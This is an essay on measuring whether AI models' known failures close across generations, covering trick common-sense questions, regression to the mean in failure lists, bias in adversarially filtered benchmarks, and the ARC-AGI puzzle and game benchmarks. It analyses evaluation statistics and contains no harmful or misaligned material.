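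The closest thing to a proper log is *The Carwash Test, Part II*, in which the blogger chorrocks put a similar question to consumer chatbots between March and May 2026. Of 89 runs across twelve model families, 34 ended in the wrong answer. One failure closed between snapshots. In April, DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer, then labelled the question a riddle and switched to "walk". In May, its reasoning still treated the question as a possible riddle, but it kept the right answer. DeepSeek had updated the model in between, and the blogger doesn't claim to know whether the update targeted the question.

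The log also records a regression. Mistral 3 answered correctly in two of its three modes, but its replacement, Mistral Medium 3.5, answered correctly in none. Each entry is a single run, though, and a model that passes half the time has a 25% chance of failing one test and passing the next, so neither change is certain.

Settings matter as much as the model's version. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both failed with reasoning mode off and passed with it on. GPT-5.2 also passed with reasoning off inside Microsoft Copilot, where the blogger had added an instruction not to search. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found an even larger effect with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model passed 100 out of 100 times when its instructions contained only a reasoning procedure called STAR. When the procedure was placed inside two longer sets of instructions from a real product, the model passed 0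 out of 20 times with one and 6 out of 20 with the other. If the instructions change between model generations, a log could therefore record a closure or regression that the change of model didn't cause.

### New questions with the same catch

The stronger check is whether models now handle other questions with an obvious but misleading cue. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 142 such questions. The models averaged 61.5% on questions where an object had to be at the destination, as with the car, and between 82% and 93% on four other kinds.

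A correct answer to a question like this can come from a model that simply thinks driving is the safe choice. So Li and colleagues also wrote 100 pairs of questions. In one version the catch applies, and in the other a small edit removes it, for example by replacing a couch that is too heavy to carry with a lamp. They measured

selectivity = P(cautious answer when the catch applies) − P(cautious answer when it doesn't)

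The cautious answer is the one that allows for the catch, such as driving. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always says "drive" scores 0. The ten models in this test date from July 2026 or earlier:

| | Cautious when the catch applies | Cautious when it doesn't | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
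| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6, which had a perfect score on the car-wash question, also got every trial with a catch right. But it gave the cautious answer on 18% of trials without a catch, compared with 10% for people. The human figure makes people look somewhat better than they are, because Li and colleagues used the same people's ratings to choose the questions. Questions about an object that had to be present were again the hardest. The average model said to drive only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car.

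Paired questions also help identify fixes that only look successful. On the earlier questions, telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering raised the share of questions it got right on all ten tries from 66% to 75%. On the paired questions, the same instruction barely changed its accuracy when the catch applied and made it about 5 percentage points more likely to see a catch where there was none.

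*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) moves further from the original with 1,145 requests that can't work as stated, such as lighting a lighter 50 metres under water or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't go on to give a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 54.8%.

Successive models from one developer give a rough estimate of how fast this kind of failure closes. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 55.5% of the items and Opus 4.7 failed 45.2%, so the number of failures fell by 19%. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 it fell by 7%. If every later generation removed the same share, half the failures would be gone after three to four generations of Claude and nine to ten of GPT. These were small version updates, and a major release might remove many more. The figures are also net of any items that the older model passed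 and the newer one failed. The items were new, but both newer models came out after the car-wash question went viral, so training on similar traps may have helped them.

Wu and colleagues kept only items that a strong model had failed during construction, so the failure rates don't describe everyday use. The choice of items may also affect which models seem to improve. DeepSeek V4 Pro avoided 14.4% of these traps, compared with 23.8% for the older DeepSeek R1, but it improved slightly on R1's selectivity on Li and colleagues' pairs.

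## How much of the apparent closing is a selection effect?

The share depends mostly on how people found the failures. If each failure was listed after a single wrong answer, a third or more could seem to close without any change in the model. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that only 54% of the apparent improvements on single tries were reliable in data on three GPT models. Chance explains far less when an old model fails all ten tries and its successor passes all ten, as happened with Claude on the car-wash question. Other selection effects make weaknesses look more permanent than they are.

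### Why a failure may vanish on a second try

Items chosen for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one when tested again, an effect called regression to the mean. A medical paper, *Implementation Science Workshop*, explains it by treating any measurement as a true value plus or minus random error. A patient with a very high blood pressure reading probably does have high blood pressure, but chance probably raised the reading too, so the next one is usually lower, even without treatment.

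Lists of AI failures have the same problem. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. People add an item to a list because they saw a wrong answer, and some of those answers were bad luck. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, but turning it down to zero doesn't remove the variation, according to *ReasonBENCH* (2025).

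### An unchanged model that seems to improve

Suppose a model tries 1,000 items once each. It has a 95% chance of getting each of the 900 easy items right and a 10% chance on each of the 100 hard ones. On average it fails 45 easy items and 90 hard ones, so the list of failures has 135 entries.

Now the same model tries those 135 items again. It passes about 43 of the 45 easy items and 9 of the 90 hard ones. That makes about 52 passes, or 38% of the list, although the model has not changed. If a new model had taken the second test, a researcher might have reported that 38% of the failures had closed.

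An error bar wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it allows for chance in the second test but not for how the items were chosen. The usual 95% interval around 38% runs from 30% to 47%, well above zero.

Counting a failure as closed only after ten correct answers out of ten helps less than you might expect, because the rule can't remove items that were never real failures. An easy item has a 60% chance of passing that test, so about 27 of the 135 failures, or 20%, would still seem to close.

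It works better to try each item several times before listing it:

| Rule for listing a failure | Items listed | Hard items among them | Share the unchanged model passes on its next try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on one try | 135 | 90 | 38% |
| Wrong on two out of two | 83 | 81 | 12% |
| Wrong on three out of three | 73 | 73 | 10% |
| Wrong on at least two out of three | 104 | 97 | 15% |

The last column can't fall below 10%, because the model gets even the hard items right one time in ten. Requiring three failures in a row adds only 218 tries, since an item drops out as soon as the model passes it, but this rule misses 27 of the 100 hard items. The two-out-of-three rule misses only 3, but it needs at least two tries per item, for a total of about 2,100.

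### How much do answers vary in practice?

Xu and Wu tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 900 questions, asking each model every question 50 times. The questions covered specialist knowledge, olympiad mathematics and following instructions. They called a question reliably improved if its success rate rose by at least 20 percentage points and the rise was statistically significant.

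They then drew one random answer from each model to each question, to imitate an ordinary test. Across all the comparisons, 221 items went from wrong to right. Of these, 120 had reliably improved, 25 had hardly changed, 10 had reliably got worse, and 66 were too uncertain to classify. The single answers also missed more than half of the 255 real improvements. Xu and Wu had chosen benchmarks on which the models were neither always right nor always wrong, so chance probably matters less on a typical test.

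Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found something similar in updates to two small open models, Llama and Qwen. For Llama, a quarter of the changes seen with one try per item were within the range of chance, and one try per item missed 42% of the reliable changes. Three tries per item were enough for good reliability.

Cacioli also looked at which questions changed. Among questions that the older Llama model got right at most 20% of the time, 163 reliably improved and none got worse. Among those it got right at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none improved. This looks like regression to the mean, but part of the pattern came from the study's design, because Cacioli had excluded questions that both versions always got wrong. Those were the clearest cases of a weakness that persisted.

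Kelly and colleagues ran each of the very simple questions in their elementary exam six times. Roughly half of the models' shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest came from intermittent failures, on questions that it got right in only some runs.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of variation:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between answers to the same question

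In the 1,000-item example, with a right answer scored as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the total variance is 0.117. Differences between the questions contribute 0.065 and chance contributes 0.052. Asking each question more times reduces only the effect of chance. That is enough to find out whether particular failures have closed. Anyone making a claim about a whole category, such as counting objects, must also allow for the possibility that another sample of questions would have given a different result.

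Repeated tries can make much smaller differences between models detectable. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models that score about 50% must differ by 11 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable if a researcher compares only their overall scores. Comparing them problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many tries reduces it to between 2 and 4.

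Even these error bars may be too narrow. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that results also depend on the wording of the prompt, the temperature and the model that marks the answers. Adding more questions doesn't reduce the uncertainty from these choices.

### Questions chosen because one model fails them

Repeated tries correct for bad luck, but a second bias remains. A question that a model fails every time may be unusually hard for that model but easy for others of similar ability.

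Researchers met this problem when they began building tests out of models' mistakes. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a website where people try to write examples that a target model gets wrong and another person would get right, and other people then check the examples. Kiela and colleagues warned that the results might depend too heavily on the target model. They suggested targeting several models with different designs, but admitted that this couldn't guarantee a fair test of future models.

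The target model's score means very little on a test built from its own mistakes. Bowman (2021) notes in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that if a model ever makes mistakes, collecting them produces a test on which it scores zero.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the bias with 18 models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each model in turn to filter out the easy examples from four language tests, then gave all the models what remained. In one test, models judge whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full version, but none scored above 45% on the version filtered with the strongest model.

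Filtering made the tests harder for every model, but not equally. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when the test had been filtered with a model built on the same base, and none rose. Phang and colleagues saw the same bias in examples that people had written to fool a model called RoBERTa-Large. Most other models scored about as well as guessing, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly worse. A later model could therefore have scored higher than RoBERTa-Large by choosing answers at random.

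Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, explains why the bias has a fixed direction. Suppose a benchmark keeps only questions that fewer than half of a panel of models can solve. One model's answer affects whether a question is kept only when the other models' results leave it on the borderline. The question is then kept if the model fails it and dropped if the model solves it. Being on the panel can therefore lower a model's score on the finished benchmark but never raise it, as long as the same answers are used for both filtering and scoring.

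Li estimated this penalty by drawing panels at random from old test results. On a programming benchmark, a panel member lost 4.1 percentage points when the panel had 8 models and 0.4 points when it had 96. When Li scored the members on their answers to a reworded version of the same tasks, the penalty with 8 models fell to about 1.2 points. Most of the penalty was therefore specific to the answers used in the panel's vote, and about a third carried over to new answers from the same model.

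The penalty also affects related models. When half of an eight-model panel came from one line of models, other models from that line lost about 0.7 points compared with a more varied panel. If successors are affected like these related models, they receive only a small part of the original model's penalty, so comparing a model with its successor on such a test would exaggerate the improvement.

The bias doesn't always fall on the expected model, though, and it doesn't always change the ranking. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) used a small DeepSeek model to remove easy programming problems, and this hurt a small Qwen model more than it hurt the DeepSeek models. Li found that models well above the guessing level stayed in about the same order on the questions that MMLU-Pro, a filtered benchmark, kept from an older test. Most of the excess changes in order involved models that were close to guessing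 or came from the model family that supplied half the filtering panel.

Public lists of failures can have the same bias, even without a formal panel. The car-wash question became famous because four chatbots got it wrong, and none of them was Google's, so a comparison on that question may make Google's models look better than they are.

### Why weaknesses can look more permanent than they are

People tend to stop talking about a failure once models get it right. If 40 of 50 well-known failures close and disappear from discussion, the 10 that people still quote will all be open. Somebody who traced the history of only those 10 would conclude that no failure had ever closed.

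Old failures can also be mistaken for current ones. In 2017, researchers showed that adding a distracting sentence to a passage could cause programs to answer questions about it incorrectly. Bowman found that later papers still cited this as a weakness of current systems, although models from 2019 made only about half as many errors. He also randomly sampled ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed the limitations of language models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and the median delay between a model's release and the paper was nearly three years. A reader would therefore have been comparing newer models' successes with failures found in older models.

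Benchmarks disappear in a similar way. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes how researchers retire a test once models do well on it. The best score rose from about 34% to 96.8% on GSM-8K, a test of school arithmetic, and from 6.2% to 94.8% on MATH, a harder mathematics test. Xu and Wu rejected MMLU-Pro for their study because the models' success rates were at or near 0% or 100% on 28 of 30 sample questions. Their choice made sense for measuring change, but anyone who looks only at the tests in current use will find models struggling.

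Striking mistakes also spread whether or not they are common. If a million people ask a question that a model answers correctly 99.9% of the time, about a thousand of them will have a wrong answer to share. Kelly and colleagues began with failures that had spread on social media, and one of their criteria for a question was "shock value". A question also had to produce at least one error when five models tried it four times each. A question that every model gets right 95% of the time would meet that condition 64% of the time, if the tries were independent. So a question's inclusion doesn't show that the earlier models usually got it wrong. Most of the models in the main test came out after Kelly and colleagues had written the questions, which limits the bias in their scores. Some bias remains because some of the tested models' answers influenced the final choice of questions.

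The exam's human baseline has a selection effect too. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of four people solved it, and calculated the 90.8% human accuracy from those same answers. Before the selection, people averaged 80.3%, and a new group would probably score somewhat below 90.8% on the final questions. The best models scored above 90.8% on a single try, so their lead over people may be larger than it looks, and the gap for models that scored below people may be smaller.

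Faulty questions are another reason why failures seem to persist. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 10 more items in the 1,000-item example, so the model always "fails" them. They make up only 1% of the test but 12% of the items failed on all three tries, because repeated tries remove the unlucky failures and keep every faulty question.

This happened with *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very hard academic questions that accepted only questions leading models got wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 of its physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Correcting such errors can look like sudden progress. On the questions revised in *HLE-Verified* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 19% to 49%, although the model had not changed.

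### What researchers can do, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to test the old model again alongside the new one. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* makes the same point about medical programmes, which can seem to work when patients would have improved anyway. In the 1,000-item example, suppose a new model fixes half of the 90 hard items on the list, raising the chance of success on those 45 from 10% to 95%. It would pass about 90 of the 135 items, so 67% of the list would appear closed. The old model would pass 52 on a retest, so the real improvement is 38 items, or 28% of the list.

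This control doubles the number of runs and is possible only while the old model is available. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to select questions, but Google withdrew that model before the main test and redirected requests to a newer one. It is safer to run the control as soon as somebody finds the failure.

Researchers can also keep discovery separate from follow-up. At a minimum, they should not count the wrong answer that put an item on the list as the old model's score. A stricter approach is to use one set of models to find the items and another for the final comparison. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) did this in a test of social bias, for about $150 per attribute (such as race). But the discovery models were slightly smaller than the ones evaluated, and a smaller model may not reveal weaknesses specific to a stronger one.

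Another option is to write new questions of the same kind and give them to both models. The old model needs to take them too, because it may pass them despite failing the original question. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, when one of the 12 best models failed any question in a group of four related ones, it usually had trouble with only that question and answered the other three correctly every time. Testing only the new model on those three would have made its success look like progress.

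New questions cost money to write and check. Kiela and colleagues put the cost at about $1 per example written to fool a model, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 per ordinary example. New questions also don't remove every selection effect. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) chose types of problem on which Claude Sonnet 5 had failed, and dropped one type because the model solved it. Its final test used fresh problems, but the paper warns that this does not undo the effect of choosing those types.

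Logging successes as well as failures shows whether a newer model has got worse elsewhere. In Xu and Wu's single-answer comparison of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, 25 of 300 instruction-following items went from wrong to right. GPT-5.5 got about 35% of the items wrong, so a log of only its failures would have shown roughly a quarter of them fixed. But 47 other items went from right to wrong, and the newer model was worse overall under strict marking, mainly because it followed exact formatting rules less well. In the 1,000-item example, a full log means retesting all 1,000 items instead of 135.

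A full log also lets researchers estimate the regression without running the old model again. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls an extreme score towards the average:

expected score on a retest = w × first score + (1 − w) × average score

Here w is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between questions. In the example it is 0.065 / 0.117, or about 0.56, and the average score is 86.5%. For a question the model failed, the expected score on a retest is 0.56 × 0 + 0.44 × 86.5%, the same 38% as before. Estimating w requires repeated tries on at least a sample of the questions, including some the model passed the first time. A public list of failures includes neither the successes nor the repeated tries, so nobody can correct it this way afterwards.

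## Is it getting harder to find easy tasks that models fail?

Easy tasks that models fail are probably getting harder to find among abstract puzzles, but they still exist elsewhere. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released 135 games that people learn by playing, and every frontier model scored below 1%. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. But it solved only 52% of the *TuringSpace* CAPTCHAs in which the scene changes over time.

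### Chollet's criterion

François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize foundation and designs its benchmarks, wrote in its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that AGI will have arrived once it is impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". ARC Prize (2025) built on this by defining the remaining gap as the set of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. The gap is zero when nobody can find any more such tasks.

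The criterion compares models with humans, so a model could meet it and still be far better at mathematics than at puzzles. It is also hard to tell when a model has met it. If people stop finding failures, there may be few left, or people may be looking in the wrong places. No finite search can show that there are none. Even if a model passed 300 randomly chosen easy tasks, its true failure rate could be as high as 1%, using the usual 95% confidence level.

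ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives another definition of AGI, a system that learns as efficiently as people do. A system could meet one definition but not the other. If developers trained a model on every easy task anyone thought of, the gap might disappear even though the model still needed thousands of examples to learn what a person picks up from three.

### Two sets of grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas, such as objects and symmetry.

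This test stayed hard for AI for about five years. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its latest benchmark. GPT-4o solved 5% in 2024. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. With 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%, but that run cost about $4,560 per puzzle, while the foundation had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the puzzles published for practice, so the result was partly a targeted fix.

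For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation kept the format and looked for things the new reasoning models got wrong. It removed puzzles that programs had solved by brute force in 2020 and added ones in which a symbol has a meaning, several rules interact, or the right rule depends on the context. More than 400 people tried the puzzles, and a puzzle entered the evaluation sets only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. The o3 preview scored an estimated 4%.

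*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best contest entry of 2025 scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, gives 52.9% for GPT-5.2 at $1.90 per puzzle. By March 2026, The Decoder was calling the benchmark effectively saturated. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 89.2% for Claude Fable 5 in June and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November.

The foundation suspects that training on similar puzzles explains some of this progress. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the colour code of ARC puzzles, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the code. A developer could have a model write new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat this millions of times. The model could then do well on the test with much less ability to handle unfamiliar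 problems.

### 135 games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but has to find out what these actions do and what the goal is. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

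The foundation set up its own studio to build the games. Each developer worked on three or four at a time, and coming up with a game was often harder than programming it. The games could not use letters, numbers, recognizable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". They also had to differ from one another. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. Random play could win a level at most once in 10,000 tries.

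In the human tests, 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games and played for 428 hours. A game qualified only if at least two of about ten people finished every level the first time they saw it. The foundation made 25 of the final games public and kept 110 private. It also made the private games harder and different from the public ones, so that practising on the public games would help less.

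The scores below are for private games. They come from *Results*, the launch paper and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

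A score of 100% means the model finished every level in no more actions than the median person who completed it. Other developers' models had passed 97% by mid-November.

### How much of the failure was the harness?

The last two scores in the table come from a harness called the Provider Adapter, which differs from the standard harness the foundation uses to compare developers. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarizes the conversation when it gets long.

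ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do, and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter. Even with reasoning set to "none", the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. A model in that setting should have little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain may come from how the adapter handles long conversations.

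Earlier models had the same problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and summarize its history. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the foundation's later results for GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion.

More elaborate harnesses did even better. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against the game so far and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games. That figure is somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues used Fable 5 to rerun every game on which Opus 4.8 scored below 80 and kept the better result.

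A harness built around known games may not help with others. In the foundation's tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another game.

The scores below 1% in March therefore overstated the models' weakness, because part of the failure came from a setup that discarded most of a model's reasoning after every move. The foundation defends its standard harness on the grounds that it treats all developers alike and that a future AGI should manage under those conditions. But the people in its study could remember their plans, so the adapter arguably gives a fairer comparison with them. The gap remains in the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score at 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

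### A failed prediction about learning

Before the launch, the foundation expected that models would need far more exploration than people, even on games they solved. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation now describes the pattern as almost binary, with a frontier model either failing to understand a game or understanding it and playing about as efficiently as a person.

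This is evidence against the idea that language models always need much more experience than people to learn something new, but only if experience is measured in moves, because the count leaves out any thinking between them. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted.

The foundation doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The models also received each frame as text, so ARC-AGI-3 didn't test whether they could interpret images.

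### Are the tasks still easy for people?

An easy task is supposed to be one that most people do easily, and many of the games don't meet that standard. ARC Prize has published 342 human attempts at the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, and only 145 of those attempts (42%) finished the game. Only 6 of the 25 games were finished by more than half of their players. Just 2 of 14 people finished bp35, the game on which the Duke harness didn't help.

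To be included, a game had to be finished by at least two of ten testers. A game that only one person in ten could finish would still have a 26% chance of meeting that requirement. "100% solvable by humans" therefore means that somebody can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The tasks have also become more demanding for people with each version:

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
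|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds per puzzle | 5 minutes per puzzle | 8 minutes per finished game |
| Average human success | 64% | 60% | 42% of attempts at public games |
| Best AI score around release | About 20% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Near-saturation | 87.5% after five years | 89.2% after at most 15 months | 99.95% after five months |

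The human success rates aren't fully comparable, because finishing every level of a game is a stricter requirement than solving one puzzle. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% under the benchmark's scoring rules, which give partial credit.

The table may show that the foundation had to move towards harder tasks because AI could already do the easy ones, which would suggest that easy tasks that models fail are getting harder to find. But the foundation also wanted to test longer chains of reasoning and then exploration, which take people more time anyway.

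### What comes after ARC-AGI-3

The foundation announced the results of its 2026 contests on 4 December. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, which EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports. On ARC-AGI-3, the winning team scored 72.56%, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

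Contestants had to run their systems offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open model compressed to fit. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using a single graphics card for nine hours. The agents test their guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and save the confirmed rules, the rejected ones and any useful programs in files. Frieder credits the score to many separate design choices rather than to any single idea.

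These systems were built for a particular benchmark, so they count as targeted fixes. They show that thousands of teams working on a known weakness can fix it quickly and cheaply, but not that it would have gone away without that work.

According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 should arrive in the first quarter of 2027 and will test the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. Inventing things isn't easy for most people, so a model that failed such a test might still satisfy Chollet's criterion. The new focus could mean that the foundation is running out of easy tasks, or that it now cares more about whether AI can do original research.

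Each benchmark has also lasted a shorter time than the one before. Work on ARC-AGI-3 had begun by December 2024, so it took at least 15 months to build, nearly three times as long as GPT-6 Astra's developers needed to beat it after release. If new versions appeared once a year and lasted five months, the foundation would have no unbeaten benchmark for more than half of each year. These lifespans show how fast models overcome known failures, but researchers have to measure directly how hard it is to find new ones.

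### Counting candidates

The simplest measure is the average number of candidate tasks researchers try for each one that people find easy and the model reliably fails. If 20 of 100 candidates meet this test with an older model, and 5 of 1,000 do with a newer one, the average rises from 5 candidates to 200, a 40-fold increase. Because the later search found only five such tasks, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 15-fold to 100-fold.

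The comparison assumes that nothing changed except the model. In practice, several other things could change:

- Searchers learn what models get wrong. Their later candidates are then better aimed, and the rate falls too little.
- Searchers keep using familiar tricks that developers have already fixed. The rate then falls too much.
- The standard for "easy" moves. Accepting tasks that only two people in ten can do makes survivors much easier to find.
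- The harness improves, which removes failures without any change in the model.

A fairer method is to have people write all the candidate tasks without seeing any model's answers, then give them all to both models. That keeps the search constant, but it will miss failures that people discover only by experimenting with a particular model.

The cost of finding a survivor also depends on the cost of each candidate. If each candidate costs $10 to write and check, a survivor costs $50 when 1 in 5 candidates survives and $2,000 when 1 in 200 does. If an AI system can produce and check candidates for $0.20 each, a survivor at 1 in 200 costs $40, which is less than the original $50 even though the search needs 40 times as many candidates.

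ARC-AGI-3's production is unusually well documented, but the records don't include the survival rate. The foundation tested 414 candidate games and released 135, about one in three. It rejected games that people couldn't finish, that random play could win or that were too much alike, but its rules didn't require that a frontier model fail a game. If each tester came once, the participation fees alone totaled between $56,000 and $68,000, or roughly $400 to $500 per released game. The number of testers per item about tripled between ARC-AGI-2, which had more than 400 testers for 360 evaluation puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3, which had 486 testers for 135 games.

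Huang and colleagues' automated search, ProbeLLM, comes closer to a real measurement. Its error rates work out to 1.3 questions per failure for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 3.4 for GPT-5.2, released just under three years later. Failures had become harder to find, but finding them still wasn't difficult. Many of the questions would have been difficult for most people too, so the figures don't show whether failures on easy tasks also became harder to find.

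### How likely is the next failure to be a new kind?

Candidates per survivor can't distinguish a model that keeps making the same mistake from one with endless different weaknesses. For that, researchers can use the Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use to judge how many species a survey has missed. They collect reports of failures, sort them into kinds and count the kinds that appear only once:

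P(next report is a new kind) ≈ N₁ / N

Here N is the number of reports and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If 200 reports include 30 kinds seen once, the chance that the next report shows a new kind is about 30 / 200, or 15%.

We can see why this works by picking one of the 200 reports at random and imagining that it came last. It would have been new only if no other report was of the same kind, which is true of 30 of the 200. The estimate is fairly rough. If another 15 kinds appeared exactly twice, the 95% interval would run from about 8% to 22%.

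The method assumes that reports are independent samples from one unchanging process. Public lists of failures badly violate that assumption. If the car-wash question went viral and brought in another 100 reports of the same mistake, the estimate would fall from 15% to 10%, although no model had changed. The estimate also depends on how failures are sorted. If a researcher sorted the original reports into narrower kinds and 60 of those kinds appeared only once, the estimate would double from 15% to 30%.

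The 15% is also a share of future reports, not a count of missing kinds. It could come from one common weakness that the first 200 reports missed by luck, or from thousands of rare ones. And it covers only the places where people already look, so it can't be used to estimate how many kinds exist elsewhere.

Multiplying the two measures gives the chance that a candidate reveals a new kind of failure. At 1 in 5 and 15%, that chance is 3%, or about one new kind for every 33 candidates. At 1 in 200 and the same 15%, it is about one for every 1,333. The transient view predicts that the number of candidates needed to find each new kind will keep growing. If it stopped growing while models kept overcoming old failures, that would be turnover.

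Huang and colleagues' results allow a crude version of the estimate. If each ungrouped failure was the only example of its kind, the next failure would have a 32% to 50% chance of being of a new kind. The true figure is probably lower, because some ungrouped failures may have been of the same kind and ProbeLLM tried variations on questions that a model had just failed.

### Few failures, or the wrong places?

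Two teams that search separately can estimate how many kinds of failure remain unfound. Suppose one team finds 40 kinds and the other finds 30, including 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If the second team also found 30% of all the kinds that exist, there are about 100 in total, of which the two teams together found 58. A smaller overlap would suggest that more kinds remain.

This works only if the teams don't share blind spots. If both consist of programmers who like text puzzles, they will find and miss many of the same failures. A better second team might include a nurse, a warehouse worker and a primary school teacher, or people who have never read about AI failures.

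A benchmark's design can narrow the search for easy tasks that models fail. The foundation made the games in ARC-AGI-3 turn-based because it wanted to test reasoning rather than perception or reflexes. That was sensible for its purpose, but it left out changing scenes, where GPT-6 Astra did worst on *TuringSpace*.

### What models still fail in late 2026

The clearest remaining failures are visual. GPT-6 Astra still trails people by 20 percentage points on *TuringSpace*, and GPT-5.5 solved only about a tenth of the simple tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers*. The best models do very well on a single try at Kelly and colleagues' elementary exam, but even there they are less reliable over repeated tries and variants.

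The result for *An Exam for Active Observers* is from July 2026, and current models may do far better. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 in May, and GPT-6 Astra almost solved it four months later. *TuringSpace* is better evidence about late 2026 because it tested GPT-6 Astra itself. The low scores there can't come from a general inability to explore or plan, since Astra did both very well on ARC-AGI-3. They could still come partly from the harness, for example if it shows the model a moving scene as a few still images.

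Common-sense questions with a catch, like the one about the car wash, also remained a problem for models released by July.

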